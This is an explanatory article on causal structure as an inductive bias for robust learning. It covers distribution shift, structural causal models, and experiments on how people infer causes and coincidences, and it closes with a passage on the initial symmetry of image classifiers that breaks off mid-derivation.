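# Causal structure as an inductive bias for robust learning

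## What are inductive bias, distribution shift and causal structure?

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. Engineers build in some biases deliberately, and others come with the training method. Researchers who work on causality have proposed a preference for rules that follow causal structure, meaning what produces what, over rules that follow what happened to occur together in the training data. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that causal knowledge should carry over to changed conditions, whereas purely statistical knowledge holds only while conditions stay fixed.

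### Inductive bias

Suppose someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels, and every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier could separate these photographs perfectly by the shape of the animal or by the colour of the ground. The training data give no reason to prefer either rule, and another million photographs of cows on grass would not change that.

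*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder version as a thought experiment. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, and the trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. The occasional training picture of a cow off the grass contradicts the colour rule, but such pictures are so rare that misclassifying them raises the training error only slightly.

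When several rules fit the training data equally well, the choice between them has to come from something other than the data, which is the learner's inductive bias. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, connect this to the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a fully general learning algorithm because any algorithm generalises better on some distributions than on others. The bias can sit in the network's architecture, in a penalty in the training objective, or in the optimisation method. A standard example is convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so the network detects a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. This helps the network recognise a cow at the left edge of the frame when most training cows stood in the middle. It does not make the network rely on the cow rather than the meadow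 behind it, since both can appear anywhere.

Goyal and Bengio also treat inductive biases as "training data in disguise", because more data can often make up for a weak bias. In the cow example, however, more data would help only if it were of a different kind, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Most people can recognize a cow by its shape without such photographs, which fits a general human preference for causes.

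### Distribution shift

The colour rule works as long as every future cow also stands on grass. It fails under distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it encounters in use. The standard theory of learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Goyal and Bengio point out that if one drops this assumption, one can conclude nothing about accuracy on the new distribution. One must instead make an assumption about how the old and new distributions are related.

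Write x for the inputs and y for the label. The joint distribution of the two factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses these factors to distinguish the kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x), the relation of label to input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Even if what counts as a pedestrian is the same after dark, the model can make mistakes because it has no nighttime training examples, and its inductive bias alone determines how it extends its rule to dark images.

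A label shift changes the label frequencies p(y) but not p(x | y). *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that prevention makes rarer, while the clinical picture of infected patients stays the same. The rule for diagnosing the infection from symptoms still needs correcting. Suppose that 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people cough. If 20% of the population is infected, a person with a cough has about a 69% chance of being infected. If only 2% is infected, that chance drops to about 16%.

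Concept shift is a change between environments in p(y | x), the way the target depends on the inputs. Strict definitions also require p(x) to stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* mentions classes that people define relative to a frame of reference. "Expensive" would be one, since the same rent can be expensive in one town and cheap in the next. Under the looser definition, the cough is also a case of concept shift, because the meaning of the symptom changed along with the frequency of the disease.

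An environment, or domain, is one set of conditions under which someone collects data, such as a hospital, a region or a camera. The images in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) come from twenty camera traps that monitor animal populations. Each camera is fixed at one location, so the background hardly varies within a camera but varies a good deal between cameras. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries in which cows stand in green pastures 80% and 90% of the time. If we also assume that half the photographs in each country show cows and half show camels, and that camels stand on green ground 20% of the time in the first country and 10% in the second, then an animal on green ground is a cow with probability 80% in the first and 90% in the second. In a third country, where herders keep 90% of the cattle on beaches and 90% of the camels on grass, that probability is 10%.

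The kind of shift depends partly on which inputs a classifier uses. Here, a classifier that uses only the ground undergoes a severe concept shift, but there is no concept shift for one that uses the animal's shape, because the shape determines the label in all three countries and only the pairing of shapes with backgrounds has changed. The ground is a spurious feature, meaning an input that predicts the label in training through a relation that can change in another environment.

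### Structural causal models

To say in advance which relations can change, one needs a description of how the data come about. The usual tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how its value is produced by its direct causes and noise. Causal modelling goes back to the statistics of the 1920s and to the American biologist Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. In the notation of Schölkopf and colleagues each variable has an assignment

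X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its "parents" in a diagram of arrows) and U_i for noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The sign := marks a direction. The right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and one may not rearrange the equation as in algebra.

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the point with storks. The number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, and a common cause such as economic development could explain why. That makes a model with three variables, development Z, storks X and births Y:

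Z := U_Z
X := f(Z, U_X)
Y := g(Z, U_Y)

Z is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In a made-up example, half of all regions are less developed. Storks are common in 80% of those regions and 20% of the rest, and birth rates are high in 70% of those regions and 30% of the rest. A region with many storks is therefore less developed with probability 80%, and its chance of having a high birth rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. For a region with few storks, the chance is 0.38. A forecaster who doesn't know how developed a region is can therefore use its storks to help predict its birth rate.

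Now suppose that someone releases storks in every region, whatever its development. This is an intervention: setting a variable, or changing the mechanism that produces it, from outside the system while leaving the other mechanisms alone. In the model it means striking out the equation for X and writing X := 1 in its place. Development stays as it was, half the regions are still less developed, and the share with high birth rates is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. Removing every stork also gives 0.50. The usual notation for the probability after an intervention is P(y | do(x)), and the two quantities differ only in their weights:

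P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Seeing a stork in a region is evidence about that region, but putting one there is not. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with umbrellas. Open umbrellas suggest that it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, one that comes from outside the system, with no essential connection to human action. A drought would qualify. Some interventions fix a variable at one value, while a "soft" intervention changes the function or the noise in an equation and still lets the variable vary. The theory can therefore cover distribution shift, since one can treat a new hospital or a new country as an intervention on some of the equations.

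*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that diagnoses a disease Y from a biomarker X, such as a heart trace. The disease affects the trace, so the trace is an anti-causal feature, meaning an input that is an effect of the target. Changing the trace would not change the disease. A third variable V, such as age or body mass index, influences both the disease and the trace. If the model is used on an older population, P(V) changes but the equations for Y and X do not, so P(y | x, v) stays the same while P(y | x) generally changes. A model that uses only the trace would therefore suffer concept shift solely because the mix of patients changed.

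Blaas and colleagues simulated this with a two-valued V, in an extreme case where a high reading is a sign of disease in one group and of health in the other. They fixed the predictors in a population where 40% of patients belonged to the second group. When that share rose above 80%, the predictor that used X alone did worse than chance, while the predictor that used both X and V did no worse than before. In milder settings, the two predictors hardly differed. However, adding V can make a predictor less robust if V does not cause the disease but only correlates with it through another common cause, and that correlation is what shifts.

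### Why the same data can fit opposite causal stories

All of this assumes that the direction of the arrows is known, but data often don't reveal it. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the correlation between storks and babies could arise because storks bring babies, because babies attract storks, or because something else drives both. Observational data, which record a system without intervening on it, cannot distinguish these three diagrams without further assumptions.

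Two models with opposite causal directions can generate exactly the same distribution of data. In model A, X causes Y: X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y := X + noise, where the noise is independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In model B, Y causes X: Y is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2, and X := Y/2 + noise, where the noise is independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. In both models, X has variance 1, Y has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Because the variables are jointly normal with mean 0, these values determine their whole joint distribution, which is therefore the same in both models. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that distribution but doesn't help determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

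An intervention distinguishes model A from model B. If we set X to 3, Y averages 3 under model A but still averages 0 under model B.

With more than two variables, patterns of conditional independence can rule out some causal diagrams, but they can't always distinguish between those that remain. For example, the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ and its reverse imply the same independences. Assumptions about the shape of the functions or the noise can sometimes settle the direction, even with only two variables.

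Data from varied environments can sometimes substitute for an experiment. Suppose model A is true and X has variance 4 in a second region, with the equation for Y unchanged. The slope of the line that predicts Y from X is 1 in both regions, but the slope of the line that predicts X from Y rises from 0.5 in the first region to 0.8 in the second. That only the first slope stays the same is some reason to draw the arrow from X to Y.

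That comparison requires knowing where each piece of data came from, and common practice discards this information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the NIST handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier, but it removes the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, stresses that even separate environments help only if the spurious correlation differs between them while the relation that matters for the task stays the same. For example, if two countries both keep 90% of their cows on grass, comparing them won't reveal that the link between cows and grass is spurious.

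### The principle of independent causal mechanisms

The comparison of regions relied on the assumption that the equation for Y stayed the same when the spread of X changed. Schölkopf and colleagues call the general form of this assumption the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules, or mechanisms. Changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another.

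Their example is altitude and temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations stand at different heights in the two countries, so the distribution of altitude differs. The physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so the distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same. The reverse factorisation lacks this stability, because the distribution of altitude given temperature depends on where each country put its stations and doesn't correspond to any physical process. Independence here is a property of mechanisms, not of variables, since altitude and temperature are strongly correlated. Schölkopf and colleagues add the hypothesis, which they call sparse mechanism shift, that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms, not in all of them at once. This hypothesis is the basis for the hope that causal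 predictors will still work when the environment changes.

The principle is an assumption about the world that does not follow from the mathematics of structural causal models, since a model is still valid after all its equations are changed at once. It is plausible when the mechanisms are separate physical processes, as with a cow's anatomy and a farmer's choice of pasture. It is less plausible when design, evolution or human reaction has fitted the mechanisms to each other. For example, if a school starts to admit pupils by test score, pupils drill for the test, so the new admission rule also changes how ability affects scores.

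One could fairly answer that the model left something out, and that the equations may again be independent if it includes the admission rule as a cause of drilling. But then the principle can hold under one choice of variables and fail under another, and a single counterexample will rarely refute it. Choosing variables is already a problem for photographs, because the raw data are pixels and no single pixel represents an animal or a field. Arjovsky and colleagues call it "an awkward assumption" that a meaningful causal graph should connect such inputs.

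## How do people tell a cause from a coincidence?

In the cow and stork examples, we already knew what caused what. In ordinary life people have to work that out, often from a few cases. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, begin with James Currie, an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon. In an outbreak of a contagious illness, sixteen people fell ill and two died. Currie doused seven of the sixteen with cold water. All seven recovered, and he later used the treatment on hundreds of other patients.

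If the other nine received no cold water, then 7 of 7 patients recovered with the treatment and 7 of 9 without it. Psychologists call judging such data "causal induction" and have proposed several formulas for how people do it. Two estimate how strong a cause is, and a third measures the evidence that a cause exists. Strength and evidence can differ widely, as they do for Currie's patients.

### Causal strength

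In a typical experiment, people read that researchers injected some mice with a chemical and left others alone, and that some mice in each group expressed a certain gene. They then rate how far the chemical causes the gene's expression. The simplest formula for their ratings is the contrast ΔP, which Jenkins and Ward suggested in 1965. For a possible cause c and an effect e, it is the difference between two rates:

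ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | not c)

If 6 of 8 injected mice express the gene and 2 of 8 uninjected mice do, ΔP is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, a very simple learner strengthens or weakens the association between c and e after each trial in proportion to its prediction error. Under suitable conditions, the association settles at ΔP.

The psychologist Patricia Cheng objected in 1997 that ΔP measures covariation, not causation. Griffiths and Tenenbaum explain the difference with two imaginary experiments, each testing whether a chemical makes mice express a gene, with 60 mice per group. In the first, 30 uninjected and 36 injected mice express the gene. In the second, the numbers are 54 and 60. ΔP is 0.1 both times, yet the second chemical looks much more potent. About 54 of its 60 injected mice would have expressed the gene anyway, so it could affect only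 the other six, and it affected all of them. The first chemical could have affected 30 mice but affected only six.

Cheng's measure, causal power, therefore divides ΔP by the share of cases in which the cause had room to act:

power = ΔP / (1 − P(e | not c))

This gives 0.2 for the first chemical and 1 for the second. For the small experiment with 6 of 8 and 2 of 8, it gives 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

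The formula follows from an assumption about how causes combine. Let w₀ be the probability that background causes produce the effect, and w₁ the probability that c produces it. If each has its own independent chance to do so, the effect fails to occur only when both fail:

P(e | c) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) = w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁

Statisticians call this rule a noisy-OR. Since w₀ is P(e | not c), solving the rule for w₁ gives causal power. If a cause instead adds a fixed amount to the probability of the effect, regardless of other causes, that amount is ΔP. So the two measures estimate the strength of the same arrow under different assumptions about the mechanism. For a cause that prevents an effect, the corresponding power is −ΔP / P(e | not c), because the cause can only act on cases where the effect would otherwise have happened.

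Currie's treatment has a causal power of 1, the highest possible value. Two of the nine untreated patients died, so there were deaths for cold water to prevent, and none of the treated patients died. But people would hesitate to call cold water a perfect cure based on only sixteen patients. Neither causal power nor ΔP reflects that hesitation, because both depend only on the two death rates and not on the number of patients.

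### Causal support

Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that people are often trying to decide whether an arrow exists, which comes before the question of its strength. They compare two causal diagrams. In Graph 0, only background causes produce the effect. In Graph 1, the candidate c produces it too, by the noisy-OR rule. Causal support is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two diagrams give to the data D:

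support = log [ P(D | Graph 1) / P(D | Graph 0) ]

Neither diagram specifies the strengths, so one averages over all the values they could take. For the sixteen mice, eight of which expressed the gene, the average for Graph 0 is

P(D | Graph 0) = ∫ w₀⁸ (1 − w₀)⁸ dw₀

and for Graph 1 it is

P(D | Graph 1) = ∫∫ w₀² (1 − w₀)⁶ p⁶ (1 − p)² dw₀ dw₁, where p = w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁

The second number is about 4.9 times the first, so the support is the natural logarithm of 4.9, or 1.6. With four times as many mice and the same rates, 24 of 32 against 8 of 32, ΔP is still 0.5 and power is still 0.67, but support rises to 7.2. The data are then more than a thousand times as probable if the chemical has an effect as if it has none. Currie's patients give a ratio of 2.6 and a support of about 1.0, so the evidence for his apparently perfect cure is weaker than the evidence from the smaller mouse experiment.

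Averaging also explains how data can be evidence against a cause. Graph 1 spreads its probability over every strength from 0 to 1, and at most of those strengths, injected mice should express the gene more often. If they don't, Graph 1 has placed much of its probability on outcomes that didn't occur, and support becomes negative.

### Which formula fits people's judgements?

Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the formulas with both older data and their own. In an experiment by Buehner and Cheng, people saw sixteen mice one at a time for each of fifteen combinations of rates. Lober and Shanks gave people summary tables. In their own experiment, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 108 Stanford undergraduates to rate chemicals from 0 to 20. The table shows how well each formula's predictions correlated with the average ratings, and includes the standard chi-squared test of association for comparison.

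| Data | ΔP | Causal power | Causal support | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buehner and Cheng, causes that produce an effect | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.968 | 0.889 |
| Lober and Shanks, summary tables | 0.980 | 0.581 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 108 students | 0.943 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 0.965 |

Most of these correlations are high, partly because each formula's predictions were first passed through a curve fitted to the ratings. The pattern of errors is more informative. Lober and Shanks tested three cases with ΔP fixed at 0.4: 30 of 30 against 18 of 30, 24 of 30 against 12 of 30, and 12 of 30 against 0 of 30. Causal power falls across them from 1 to 0.67 to 0.4, but people's ratings were lowest in the middle case. Causal support is also lowest there, because a gap between two middling rates arises by chance more easily than an equal gap next to 0% or 100%.

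The Stanford students' ratings showed this dip at ΔP = 0.40 and ΔP = 0.07. At ΔP = 0.02, causal support predicts that ratings rise as the effect becomes more common without the cause. The students instead gave higher ratings when the effect occurred in 2 of 100 cases with the cause and 0 of 100 without it than when it occurred in 51 of 100 with the cause and 49 of 100 without it. People seem to give more weight to an effect that never occurs without the cause than causal support predicts.

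Varying the sample size is the clearest way to distinguish causal support from the two strength measures. In an earlier study, White varied the total number of cases and found no significant effect on people's ratings. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspected that ratings weren't sensitive enough, since people can give two studies the same number. They gave 20 people nine cards, each with the results of a different study, and asked them to rank the cards from the least to the most likely cause. Three cards had ΔP = 0.5, with groups of 4, 20 and 50 mice, and 17 of the 20 people ranked these by increasing sample size. Three other cards showed no effect, with the same group sizes, and 16 people ranked those in the opposite order, with the largest study as the least likely cause. A forced ranking can show that people take account of sample size, but not how much weight they give it.

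Another 20 people ranked five stages in the testing of an imaginary medicine. At the first stage, no patients had been tested. At the next three, the medicine had cured one, three and then twenty patients. The last stage added twenty untreated patients, who all remained ill. ΔP and causal power are undefined for the first four stages because there is no untreated group to compare with. Causal support is defined for all five, with values of 0, 0.41, 0.73, 1.29 and 23.32. Fifteen of the 20 people ranked the stages in exactly this order.

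The strength measures leave out something that people care about. It is less clear that people compute anything like causal support, since chi-squared did slightly better than causal support on the Stanford data and nearly as well on Lober and Shanks's data. But chi-squared did much worse on Buehner and Cheng's small samples.

### Coincidences

Support measures only what the data contribute. A learner also starts with some opinion of how plausible the cause is, and Bayes' rule adds the two together:

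log [ P(Graph 1 | D) / P(Graph 0 | D) ] = support + log [ P(Graph 1) / P(Graph 0) ]

The last term is the prior. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) bases a theory of coincidence on it. In this theory, a coincidence is an event that supports an alternative to what someone currently believes, but not by enough to overcome the alternative's low prior.

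An unlikely event stands out when another theory would make it much more likely. The usual definition of a coincidence, an unlikely event, leaves this out. Ten heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024 with a fair coin, but so does every other particular sequence of ten tosses, and most of those surprise nobody. The run of heads stands out because a coin that always lands heads would make it certain. Suppose that one coin in a thousand is like that. After five heads, the odds in favour of a trick coin are 32 to 999, so its probability is about 3% and the run is a coincidence. After ten heads, the odds are 1,024 to 999, just better than even, and the run begins to look like evidence of a trick coin.

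How long a run remains a coincidence therefore depends on the rival theory. Twenty heads in a row would bring a theory with a prior of one in a million to even odds, and five would be enough for a theory with a prior of one in twenty. *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004), the dissertation behind the 2007 paper, includes an experiment that compares a genetic explanation with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. People should need stronger evidence to stop calling the results a coincidence when psychokinesis is the only alternative to chance.

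Another experiment in the dissertation tested whether people infer a cause they can't see. Sixty-four people watched cartoons of cans of an unstable explosive called Nitro X. In the first scenes, an exploding can set off its neighbours after a delay, and every participant recognised the first of these scenes as a chain reaction. Then a row of cans blew up at the same instant. The row had two, three, four or six cans, with sixteen people in each group. Nobody called this a chain reaction, since they had learned that one can takes time to set off another. Most people who saw two cans thought the explosions were independent, but most who saw six inferred a hidden common cause.

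In Griffiths's model, the probability that n cans exploded independently is

P(independent) = ζⁿ / [ζ(ζ + 1) ... (ζ + n − 1)]

where ζ is a single number that reflects how rare hidden causes are and how readily cans explode by themselves. With ζ = 12, the probability of a hidden cause is about 8% for two cans, 21% for three, 37% for four and 66% for six. These values correlated with people's answers at 0.97. With only four points to match, almost any steadily rising curve would have correlated well, so the figure does little to confirm this particular formula. The more striking result is that people inferred an unseen cause from a single event. Standard methods that look for statistical dependence between pairs of cans could not have told a hidden cause from cans that set each other off.

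Real discoveries can start the same way. Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 followed very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Three observations are too few for a significance test, but Newton's physics allowed a comet to travel in an ellipse and come back, so the hypothesis that all three were the same comet already had a reasonably high prior probability. Halley predicted that it would return around the end of 1758, and it appeared that December.

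Griffiths and Tenenbaum contrast two clusters on the map of London. In 1854, cholera killed more than 500 people, most of them in a small part of Soho, and the physician John Snow found that the cases lay close around one water pump. Snow already suspected that cholera spread through water, so the cluster strengthened a theory he had reason to take seriously. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were landing in clusters and hitting the poorer districts more often. R. D. Clarke later divided part of south London into small squares and counted how many of the area's 537 bombs had fallen in each. The counts matched the Poisson distribution, as they would if the bombs had fallen at random. Random scatter can look clumped. If the squares average one bomb each, about 37% of them will have none and 8% will have three or more.

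Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude from their experiments that people judge the strength of a coincidence accurately but give new kinds of cause too high a prior. The New York lottery of 11 September 2002 fits this conclusion. It drew the digits 9-1-1, a match with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and some people explained it by the collective thoughts of New Yorkers. If the prior for such a power is far below 1 in 1,000, the power should remain very improbable after a single match. The flying bombs fit the conclusion less well. If their scatter really was random, Londoners misread the evidence itself, and a more sceptical prior would only have hidden the mistake without correcting it.

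### What people expect of causes

Priors also matter in more ordinary cases than psychokinesis. The best-known tests with children use the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone places certain blocks, called blickets, on it. The child has to work out which blocks are blickets, and researchers have since given similar puzzles to language models.

Suppose that blocks A and B together set off the detector, and then A sets it off alone. A is therefore a blicket (a block that sets off the detector), which fully explains both events, so B is still just as likely to be a blicket as any other block. That probability is about 17% if two of twelve earlier blocks were blickets, and about 83% if ten were. A simple count of how often the detector went off with B on it would be the same in both cases.

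Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik ran a test of this kind in 2004 and found that four-year-olds were more willing to call B a blicket when blickets had been common. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues extended the analysis to adults in *Bayes and blickets* (2011). They argue that people can learn a new causal relation from very few observations because they already know roughly how common such relations are and how the mechanism works.

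People also seem to expect causes to be few and strong. Lu and colleagues (2008) built this expectation into a Bayesian model as a "generic prior", meaning one that applies whatever the subject matter. If an effect never occurs without the cause, a learner who considers every causal strength equally likely gives the same probability, 1 in 9, to each possible number of successes in eight trials. A learner who expects a cause to work 90% of the time gives eight successes a probability of 43% and two successes a probability of about 1 in 44,000. The second learner would therefore hardly see a weak effect as evidence of a cause, and a larger sample with the same weak effect would do little to change that.

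Lu and colleagues report that when people judge whether a cause exists, they rely more on causal power and the effect's base rate, and less on sample size, than a Bayesian model without such priors predicts. This could also explain why White found no effect of sample size on ratings, and why the Stanford students rated 2 of 100 against 0 of 100 so highly.

Some expectations concern which kinds of things go together. In 1966, Garcia and Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that flashed and clicked as they drank. The researchers then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a toxin and gave others an electric shock. When they later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste, and those that had been shocked avoided the light and noise. As with the cow and the grass, the two cues had always occurred together, so the rats must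 have had the preference before the experiment. A rat can have this preference without any concept of cause, but it still leads the rat to the more likely cause of sickness outside a laboratory, where bad food makes rats ill more often than flashing lights do.

A more abstract expectation, causal invariance, is central to Cheng's later work, including a 2017 paper with Hongjing Lu. By default, people assume that a cause keeps its power when the background causes change. For example, the chemical with a ΔP of 0.5 and a causal power of 0.67 might be given to a strain of mice in which 70% express the gene without it. Adding ΔP to the new base rate would give a prediction that 120% of injected mice express the gene, which is impossible. Using causal power gives 0.7 + 0.67 × 0.3, or 90%. If the real figure were 75%, a learner who assumes invariance would suspect that the new strain differs in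 some relevant way and look for the missing variable.

Causal invariance links the psychology to distribution shift, because a new strain of mice is a new environment. Gershman makes this connection in his Harvard lecture slides, *Lecture 15*, using the cow in the pasture, whose appearance stays the same when the background changes. Some mechanisms are not invariant in this way. For example, drugs can interact, and some chemicals react only when a third is present. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspect that people choose a rule according to what they believe about the mechanism, rather than applying the noisy-OR rule everywhere.

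### Why a bias towards causes may pay

How useful these expectations are depends on the learner's environment, because none of them is a law of nature. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) argue that human causal thinking suits a particular niche, meaning the environment, goals and limitations of a creature that acts in an everyday world. They judge a causal model by whether it helps someone choose what to do, and an approximate one is often good enough.

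The most important feature of this niche is agency. Almost everything people observe could be confounded, but they can also intervene. Someone who notices that a light comes on whenever a switch is down might wonder whether another person controls both. Flipping the switch at an arbitrary moment takes a second and makes that explanation very unlikely. Children seem to do something similar in play. Lange and Kording cite an experiment by Schulz and Bonawitz in which preschoolers played more with a toy when they were less certain how it worked.

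Being able to act also makes false alarms less harmful, because people can check whether a pattern reflects a real cause. Suppose that a suspicious pattern has a one in twenty chance of reflecting a real cause, that checking it takes 1 unit of effort, and that knowing the cause would be worth 100 units. Each check then yields 5 units on average for 1 unit of effort, so a person who checks many such patterns will come out well ahead despite being wrong nineteen times out of twenty. This holds only if the person does check and the checking is safe.

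Interactions in the everyday world are also sparse. Most objects in a room are stationary, and an event usually involves only two or three of them. Lange and Kording describe a vase that falls and shatters. One could explain this by kinetic energy, material stress and the spread of cracks through countless molecules, but for most purposes it is enough to know that the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Looking for one or two strong causes saves attention and memory, and it usually finds the right ones because interactions are sparse. People have made this strategy more reliable by building light switches and other devices that do one thing when someone presses them.

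Finally, things of the same kind behave alike. A person who has never seen a balloon fall on a porcupine can still predict the outcome, because needles pop balloons and quills resemble needles. Lange and Kording point out that standard structural causal models handle such analogies awkwardly, because each model describes a fixed set of variables and has no natural way to apply knowledge about cups to bowls. *Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) addresses a related problem with general theories of how things work, which generate specific causal models that a learner then tests against data.

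This account plausibly explains why the biases would be useful, but Lange and Kording do not measure how sparse everyday interactions are, or how much worse people would manage without the bias. The argument also depends heavily on the ability to intervene, which a system that learns only from a fixed collection of photographs lacks.

### Illusions of causality

A learner that is quick to see causes will sometimes see them where there are none. If a loud noise happens to coincide with a light going out, people may briefly feel that the noise put out the light. Lange and Kording use this example to show how strongly people rely on timing. In another of their examples, people who watch a moving ball strike a stationary one see the first launch the second, although physically the two act on each other equally. For an observer moving with the first ball, the roles are reversed. Lange and Kording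 suggest that people credit the moving object because most things around them are at rest.

Psychologists have studied a more consequential illusion with tables of cases. In a common version, people read records of fictitious patients, most of whom recover, at the same rate with or without a certain medicine. ΔP is therefore zero, yet many people judge that the medicine works, and the impression tends to be stronger when recovery is common. Griffiths and Tenenbaum find the same trend in Buehner and Cheng's data. Even when injected and uninjected mice expressed the gene equally often, people gave the chemical higher ratings if more of the mice expressed it.

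Griffiths and Tenenbaum reply that the trend is reasonable if people are weighing evidence. If no mouse in either group of eight expresses the gene, the chemical had eight chances to produce an effect and never did. If all the mice express it, the chemical had no chance to show an effect, so the experiment provides almost no evidence either way. Causal support matches this reasoning. It is about −2.2 when no mice express the gene, −0.7 when half of each group do and 0.3 when all of them do. A rating scale that starts at zero has no negative numbers for evidence against a cause, so someone who means "I can't tell" has to choose a number above zero.

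The reply explains the trend, but it justifies people's answers less than it may seem to. Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave their own students a scale of strength, running from a chemical that does not cause the gene's expression to one that causes it every time. Someone who answers a question about strength by reporting on the evidence will mislead anyone who takes the answer literally. The reply also doesn't justify concluding that the medicine works after seeing equal recovery rates in two large groups. If 50 of 100 people recover in each group, the evidence counts against any sizeable benefit.

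Johansen and Osman (2015) note that believers in the paranormal tend to treat coincidences as evidence of mysterious causes. On the rational account, such beliefs come from the same method that led Halley to predict a comet's return and Snow to trace cholera to a water pump. Whether the method's successes justify its errors depends on whether people go on to test what they suspect. Halley's theory could be tested because it predicted when the comet would appear. A doctor who gives every patient a cure he believes in never sees what would have happened without it.

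Such a doctor learns little, as measured by causal support. Twenty cures with no untreated patients for comparison give a support of 1.29, and a thousand would raise it only to about 2.0, well below the 7.2 that came from 64 mice in two groups. After a thousand cures, the doctor will probably feel much more confident than the evidence warrants, and a machine with the same bias and no way to run the comparison could make the same mistake.

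## Why does an image classifier start by treating most pixels as equally informative?

The idea that an image classifier starts by treating most pixels as equally informative comes from the mathematics of how engineers set up and train these networks. A standard classifier starts with no bias towards causes, sound or mistaken. In their 2022 post *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment*, Hobbhahn and Seiler worry that engineers will one day give machine-learning models the human habit of seeing too many causes. They leave open whether classification networks learn causal relations at all, and whether they need to, and they make no claim about pixels.

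Before it sees any data, an image classifier treats most pixels as equally informative. Training usually gives them very unequal weights. After training on handwritten digits, for example, a network may depend heavily on the middle of the frame, where the strokes are, and hardly at all on the corners. It has to learn this difference from the training images, because nothing in the untrained network favours the middle.

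Even after training, a pixel's weight is an imperfect guide to how informative the pixel is. The brightness of an animal's flank depends on both the animal and the sunlight, so a classifier can do better by subtracting the brightness of a white wall behind the animal. The best classifier therefore puts a large weight on the wall's pixels, even though they give no information about the animal on their own.

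### Symmetry at the start of training

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the pixels:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

An image classifier's starting weights are random and typically all come from the same normal distribution with mean 0, so the weights for a pixel in the centre and a pixel in the corner at first differ only by chance.

A fully connected network starts without knowing which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels of every image, in training and testing alike, are shuffled in the same random way, the pictures look like static to a person. The network still learns just as well, because each unit in its first layer takes a weighted sum of all the pixels, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained networks on the version of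 the MNIST digit task that rules out any knowledge of the pixels' layout. Their best design misclassified an average of 0.78% of the test digits over five runs, which suggests that lacking this knowledge is not much of a handicap for simple images.

The symmetry goes beyond shuffling. One can also rotate the data, so that each new input is a mixture of all the old pixels while the distances and angles between images stay the same. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, demonstrate this with linear regression. Write the training images as the columns of a matrix X and their labels as y. Gradient descent with step size α repeats the update

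w ← w − αX(Xᵀw − y)

Now rotate both the images and the weights with a matrix U for which UᵀU = I. The update gives

Uw − αUX(XᵀUᵀUw − y) = U[w − αX(Xᵀw − y)]

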